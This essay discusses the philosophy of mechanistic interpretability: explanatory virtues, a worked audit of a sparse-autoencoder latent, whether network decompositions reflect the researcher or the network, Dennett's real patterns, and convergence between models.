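When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers need some other reason to choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look for one in the philosophy of science, and take the dispute over group multiplication as an example of why it matters. They distinguish explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from explanatory values, which are whatever researchers prize in practice. For an explanation E, their virtues include:

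- accuracy, the probability that E gives to the data used to construct it;
- fruitfulness, the probability that E gives to new data;
- co-explanation, or how much better E accounts for observations together than one at a time;
- simplicity, which one can measure by the number of entities, the length of the description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it;
- being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to E improves its fit by more than it adds in complexity.

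The co-explanation of two observations, x₁ and x₂, by an explanation E is log[P(x₁, x₂ | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]. Suppose a model answers two questions about each person, each answer is "yes" half the time, and the two answers always agree. An explanation with a separate mechanism for each question gives every pair of answers a probability of ¼, while one with a shared variable gives each matching pair ½. Both account equally well for either answer alone, but the one with the shared variable has one more bit of co-explanation for every pair.

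Fruitfulness is the criterion most plausibly tied to truth, because the network determines whether a new prediction succeeds. Co-explanation is plausibly tied to truth too, provided that nobody selected the observations to suit the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count usefulness on practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness, but this kind is less plausibly tied to truth, because a latent can be an excellent classifier even if the network never uses it.

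Simplicity is harder to classify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that different measures of it can rank explanations differently. In the example of three colours and three shapes, separate latents need a dictionary of six rather than nine, but two are active per input rather than one. Specifying which latents are active takes about 3.17 bits either way, since two choices among three are equivalent to one choice among nine. Simplicity is evidence about the network only if training favours solutions that are simple by the researcher's measure. Otherwise, it just makes the explanation easier to use. The hard-to-vary criterion has the same weakness, because its formula includes a measure of complexity.

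Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of the virtues into account. Wu and colleagues, for example, computed accuracy guarantees for group multiplication. Requiring a strong guarantee from a short calculation rewards both fit and brevity. The guarantee covers only the network's outputs, so researchers still need interventions to show that the parts do what the explanation claims.

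### Auditing one claim

Suppose an SAE latent has the automatically generated description "scientists", and someone claims it is the model's variable for being a scientist. The results below are invented but resemble those of real studies.

The claim suggests an algorithm in which the model turns a name into a yes-or-no variable and uses it to answer questions such as "Did Marie Curie work in science?" The algorithm and the model nearly always agree on 100 scientists and 100 other people, so we can say that the model distinguishes scientists from other people. The latent is also active for 90 of the scientists and only 4 of the others, so it is a fairly reliable indicator of who is a scientist.

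Setting the latent to zero turns "yes" into "no" for 40 of the scientists, so the latent contributes to the model's answers. But most of the answers stay "yes", so a circuit with this latent alone is incomplete, and the researcher can no longer call it *the* variable. The researcher searches and finds two more latents, and removing all three changes nearly every "yes". Removing any one of them still has an effect after the other two are gone, so the group is minimal.

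The proposed algorithm treats all scientists alike, and causal scrubbing can test this. Swapping the latent group's values between Curie and Darwin changes nothing, but giving Curie the values of an obscure chemist often changes the model's answer for her from "yes" to "no". This happens because the latents are only weakly active for people who rarely appear in the training data. The group's activity therefore depends on how well known someone is as well as on whether they are a scientist, so the claim has to be limited to well-known people.

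The researcher swaps the group's values between randomly chosen pairs of well-known people, where half the swaps should change the answer. IIA is 88%, compared with 50% if the swaps never had any effect. The researcher can now reasonably say that the group controls the answer to this question roughly as a variable for being a scientist would.

The group might still affect the model's answer to only one question. The researcher therefore predicts, before running the test, that the same swaps will also change where the model says a person worked, from a laboratory to a studio or the reverse. The swaps do change that answer, but they don't change which prizes the model says the person won. The researcher can conclude that the model uses the group for at least two questions about people's work, but not for everything that depends on being a scientist.

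Four of five retrained SAEs contain latents with the same effects, and distributed alignment search finds a direction that works almost as well, so the effects do not depend on one training run or method. However, a larger dictionary has separate latents for physicists and biologists, so "scientist" has not yet been shown to be an indivisible unit.

The researcher then repeats the procedure on the same architecture with random weights. In this untrained network, the SAE finds latents for particular names, but swapping them has no systematic effect, which supports the claim that the trained model learned to group scientists together. If IIA had been as high on the untrained network, the earlier score of 88% would have been much weaker evidence for that claim.

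That leaves a choice between one variable for scientists and a separate variable for each field. Both predict the swaps equally well on the two questions about work, so the single variable is the better summary for those questions because it takes fewer bits to describe. If the questions were about what each person studied, separate variables would predict more. The researcher can claim that this latent belongs to a small group that encodes whether a well-known person is a scientist, and that the model uses the group to answer some questions about that person's work.

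## The argument that decompositions are relative to the researcher

In the audit of the "scientists" latent, the choice between one variable and several depended on which questions the researcher wanted to answer. If every decomposition involves such a choice, one might conclude that decompositions describe the researcher's way of thinking and not the network. The argument runs as follows:

1. A causal claim about a network's parts presupposes a choice of variables.
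2. The facts about the network's neurons and weights do not determine that choice.
3. Researchers make the choice using criteria such as sparsity, linearity and whether a part has a human name.
4. Those criteria are the researchers' own.
5. So a decomposition reflects the researchers' conceptual order and not the network's.

The first premise is hard to deny, since the comparing and copying circuits are descriptions of one system that differ on which variables are causes. But the premise is weaker than it seems, because once a researcher has said which variables to use and what to hold fixed, the network determines whether changing one variable changes another. Speed similarly depends on the chosen frame of reference. A passenger walking forward in a train travelling at 100 km/h might move at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. We can choose either frame, but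 we cannot choose to make the speed relative to the ground 50 km/h.

### Whether neurons and weights leave the choice open

The second premise is more vulnerable, because a network's architecture and training may favour some variables over others. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the functional organisation that emerges in training. They think researchers should study that organisation as biologists study an organism, by working out what the network's parts do and how they interact.

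Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and others studied for the online journal Distill. The architecture fixes some of the network's structure before training. Each filter slides over the image with the same weights, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects the same edge anywhere else. Training then produced groups of neurons that detect curves. To find out how these neurons work, the Distill team generated images that strongly activate each neuron, sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, and followed the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but it can be described briefly. Simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines and early curves combine into curves.

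The team also considered the rival hypothesis that the neurons detect particular curved objects. They showed the neurons artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference to their response. A team member then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow the description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that the curve-detection hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

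This is good evidence that the team had found the right algorithm, but weaker evidence that they had found the only right variables, because someone who started by dividing the circuit into different variables could arrive at the same weights. The example is also favourable, since many neurons in the early layers of this network respond to something people recognise. Kästner and Crook think that networks can be decomposable to different degrees, and that only research can show how decomposable a given network is.

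Language models do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. Sharkey and colleagues hope that a theory of why networks generalise will supply better units. They list several candidates, including theories of why training favours simple functions, but none has yet produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers can easily use. So the second premise is plausible on present knowledge but unproven. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps does not prove it, because a fact about training might still single out some maps as the right ones.

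Sharkey and colleagues suggest that developers could also train networks that come "pre-carved" into parts, for instance by forcing activations into a discrete code or by letting only a few components be active at once. The division into parts would then be both a human preference and a fact about the network. They report that many attempts of this kind have reduced performance, and that superposition often reappeared.

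### Criteria that a network can fail

Even researchers who believe that networks have definite features can accept much of the third premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are realists about features, yet they hold that every explanation reflects the theory and values of whoever constructs it. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that features are sparse and linear. Anyone who chooses a TopK or JumpReLU encoder, both of which discard small activations, also assumes that features are rarely important when their activations are small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision.

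The researcher's choice of training data can also determine whether an SAE's dictionary includes a concept. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and others that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have them. The language model may represent refusal in the same way in both cases.

Still, the third premise omits that researchers also choose between decompositions by intervening on the network and checking predictions. A preference for sparse or nameable parts does not determine the results of those experiments.

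On the fourth premise, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers adopt an assumption such as sparsity either because they think it is likely to be true of the data or because they think it will make the result easier to understand. A preference for parts with names is clearly adopted for the second reason. If the network relies on a concept that no human can grasp, a search for nameable parts will miss it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts" and conjecture that few or none of them matter to a network's behaviour, but they offer no argument for this. Kästner and Crook are also optimistic, because biologists have repeatedly invented new concepts for unfamiliar systems. Researchers can adopt sparsity for either reason, but if they adopt it as a guess about the network, they are making a claim that could turn out to be false.

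The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because choosing a criterion does not determine what meets it. Researchers chose to test the Othello network with linear probes, but their original labels, "black" and "white", failed the test, while "mine" and "yours" passed. Similarly, the networks in which superposition returned failed a criterion that their designers had tried to impose.

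This reply works only for criteria that some variables or networks would fail. Putnam's and Searle's labels fit almost any physical system, and an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to almost any algorithm, so meeting those standards gives us no information about a particular network. We learn more when a decomposition meets a criterion that other variables or untrained networks readily fail.

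The conclusion therefore conflates the claim that researchers' interests affect which accurate description they give with the claim that those interests make the description accurate. The premises support only the first claim. Several decompositions might still meet the same demanding criterion equally well.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to think about that case. Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if some description that exploits it is shorter than a list of the data item by item, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. The description may have exceptions, which the researcher must list separately. It is useful because it lets people predict new cases without computing every detail.

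Suppose a unit in a network is either on or off for each of 1,000 inputs. Listing its states takes 1,000 bits. One researcher has a rule that takes 50 bits to write down and is wrong about 20 inputs. Pointing to one input among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the rule and its exceptions take about 250 bits. Another researcher has a rule that takes 150 bits and is wrong about 10 inputs, which also comes to about 250. The rules must disagree on at least 10 inputs, yet both compress the data to about a quarter of its length. Dennett accepted that two such patterns in the same data can be equally real.

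More data can break a tie like this, which arose because the researchers had looked at so few inputs. If both error rates stay the same over 10,000 inputs, each exception takes about 13.3 bits to specify, and the total is about 2,710 bits for the simple rule and 1,480 for the complicated one.

Some other ties would remain however much data we had. If a layer's activations are spread evenly around a circle, any two perpendicular axes in its plane will locate every point, and rotating the axes doesn't change the description's length. The points lie on a circle in all of these descriptions. A natural extension of Dennett's test is to attribute to the network whatever all the best descriptions share, and the rest to the researcher. On this view, the circle belongs to the network and the choice of axes to the researcher, unless later layers treat one direction differently from the others. Gerasimov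 and colleagues' unstable latents may reflect a tie that more data wouldn't break.

Compression is not a neutral test, because the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. Changing languages can add at most the length of a program that translates between them. That hardly matters for a very large dataset, but it could easily change which of two descriptions of about 250 bits is shorter.

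It also matters which data the description compresses. In the example with the two numbers p and q, the best short description of the activations is about p, which has no effect on the output. That description captures a real pattern in what the layer contains, but not what the network does with it. The data must include the results of interventions to bear on a causal claim.

Kästner and Crook use Dennett's notion of a pattern to define what interpretability researchers look for. A part worth finding must be a robust pattern that underlies or maintains the system's behaviour, which is determined by the network. It must also be relevant to what someone wants to know, which depends on the person asking.

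### One true decomposition or several

The phrase "at its joints" suggests that a network has one correct division into parts. The most ambitious version of this idea is what Lewis Smith (2024) calls the strong feature hypothesis in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Its basic unit is the feature, a direction in activation space with a specific function, and it implies that any mechanism in the network can be usefully broken down into features. Some safety plans depend on this hypothesis. One proposal is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe, but this wouldn't show that the model is safe if the list left out part of what the model does.

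Smith thought that weaker versions were probably true and the strong version probably false. In the discussion under the essay, Smith pointed out that the strong version predicts that a large enough or well enough tuned SAE should settle on a fixed set of features, and knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Later evidence is mixed. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, most but not all of the directions in a mid-sized SAE persisted in every larger one. That is more stability than a sceptic would expect, but well short of a fixed set.

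In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title, mainly because of a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something would have to understand the feature. This objection applies to the idea that a feature's meaning explains the model's understanding, but not to treating directions as units of computation, which Smith considers more defensible but still doubts.

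Smith also argues that some representations may be tacit. A chess program can rank moves by applying an explicit rule to the board or by searching ahead. A program that searches might consistently favour early attacks even though no part of it stores that preference. The example undermines the search for a complete list of features. But such a program still has a definite organisation, and the example doesn't show that this organisation depends on the observer.

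Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a different form of realism. They hold that a trained network that generalises contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure, and that interpretability researchers try to extract it. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that physics predicts new observations so well that its success would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal structure did not correspond at least roughly to structure in the world. So would a researcher's success in predicting the activations at each layer and the effects of interventions, if the explanation behind those predictions did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

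The argument makes it reasonable to think that a successful explanation identifies something in the network. It does not establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that the ur-explanation is unique, because two explanations can make the same successful predictions, as the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication largely did.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness doesn't single out one explanation either. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives match the network's at each layer. A complete record of the network's calculation on an input matches perfectly. They acknowledge that such a record always exists and is rarely illuminating, so researchers need a further standard for choosing a good explanation. They accept that this standard depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. Their position is therefore less opposed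 to the relativity argument than it first appears, since they claim that there is one thing to be explained but allow that the best explanation of it varies from person to person.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that there is one true decomposition. They draw on biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both accounts describe mechanisms. They apply this reasoning to feature splitting, arguing that researchers may not need to ask whether the larger or the smaller dictionary is correct, because different levels of detail suit different purposes.

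The comparison works well when the parts are nested. Ion channels are parts of neurons, and Bricken and colleagues' latents for letters and digits in base64 are narrower versions of the latent for base64 as a whole. In each case, both descriptions can be accurate. The comparison works less well when two decompositions at the same level divide things differently, such as one with separate parts for "blue" and "square" and another with a single part for "blue square", because removing one part at a time can show that one decomposition is wrong. Feature absorption is also still a flaw even if the latents describe different levels, because it leaves gaps in what the broad latent covers.

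Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror a unique real structure. Yet a decomposition can fail to support causal understanding only if the network's causal relations differ from those it describes. Their pluralism therefore rejects the demand for a single correct decomposition but still allows that some are incorrect.

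### Whether prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist would ask only whether a decomposition helps people predict and control the network, not whether its parts are real. Sharkey and colleagues come close to this view when they define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They also ask how to carve networks at their joints, meaning how to divide them into their real parts. The two ideas may reflect different views, since the paper combines those of many researchers, but they are compatible if knowing the real parts is the best way to predict behaviour.

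Pragmatism suits much of what researchers now do. Smith observes that people still find SAEs valuable for exploration and debugging, where they use them as approximations rather than to search for a model's true variables. A latent that responds to most passages about tea can be good enough for those uses.

However, a method can succeed on familiar cases without revealing how the network works. Researchers can change a model's output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and a classifier can succeed by using information that the model ignores. These methods are as good as any for a pragmatist who cares only about the cases already tested, but one who wants to predict arbitrary new inputs and interventions has to run much the same tests as a realist.

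An example from Kästner and Crook shows why the wider aim matters. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. This finding was useful in practice, and it was also about how CLIP is organised.

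### Convergence between models

Realists can also argue that if researchers find similar features in separately trained networks, those features are unlikely to be accidents of one network or one analysis. Kästner and Crook expect findings about one language model to carry over to others, partly because a principle proposed by Cao and Yamins implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently will tend to work in similar ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and predict better. They suggest that the networks are converging on the structure of whatever produced the data.

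Separately trained models may also agree on features because their training data is similar. Language models learn from much the same kinds of text, and image classifiers from similar photographs. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them, because so many of the training photographs showed anglers with their catch. Separately trained models could easily agree on that feature, but their agreement would reflect how people photograph fish rather than anything about the fish themselves.

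But the feature would still be in the models. Two students who make the same mistake because they read the same textbook have both made it. Shared data therefore makes agreement between models weaker evidence of structure in the world, but we can still infer that each network has the feature. Shared architecture has a similar effect. Developers increasingly choose similar architectures, which Kästner and Crook welcome because it makes findings easier to transfer. But it also makes agreement between models less surprising.

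Using the same method to analyze different networks is the more serious problem for claims about a network's own parts. Suppose one network stores "blue" and "square" separately and another has a single unit for blue squares. If a sparsity penalty leads SAEs to find a "blue square" latent in both, the SAEs agree even though the networks differ. Researchers could test a method by building two such networks and checking whether it can distinguish them. For trained networks whose parts nobody knows, they would have to vary both the method and the model, and compare the results with those from untrained networks.

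Networks also do not always converge on the same solution. Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their group-multiplication networks, although all of them solved the same task and had the same architecture. Even if networks did converge, they would not necessarily use human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape.

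Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach convergence mathematically. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about their environment but explain the data with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. In the simplest case the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

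- Either part of the data is enough to determine its value.
- Once its value is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.

The bias of a coin nearly meets the conditions when the data are two long series of flips. The bias can be estimated almost exactly from either series, and for someone who already knows it, one series doesn't help predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

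Suppose one agent has a natural latent Λ, and the other has a variable M that also makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known. Translation must work because M fixes Λ. If Λ could still take more than one value once M is known, X₁ would reveal which value it has. This would be information about X₂, because X₂ determines Λ too, so X₁ and X₂ would not be independent given M. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions guarantee a translation.

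Realists can use this theorem without assuming shared training methods, since it applies to any two agents with the same predictions, including a person and a network. But it guarantees only that their variables can be translated into each other, not that the agents share parts. An agent with the single variable "blue square" can work out "blue" from it, so the translation exists even if that agent never treats colour separately. The comparing and copying circuits can also be translated into each other, although they have different causal structures. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translating function can be, so researchers would still have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses the translated variable.
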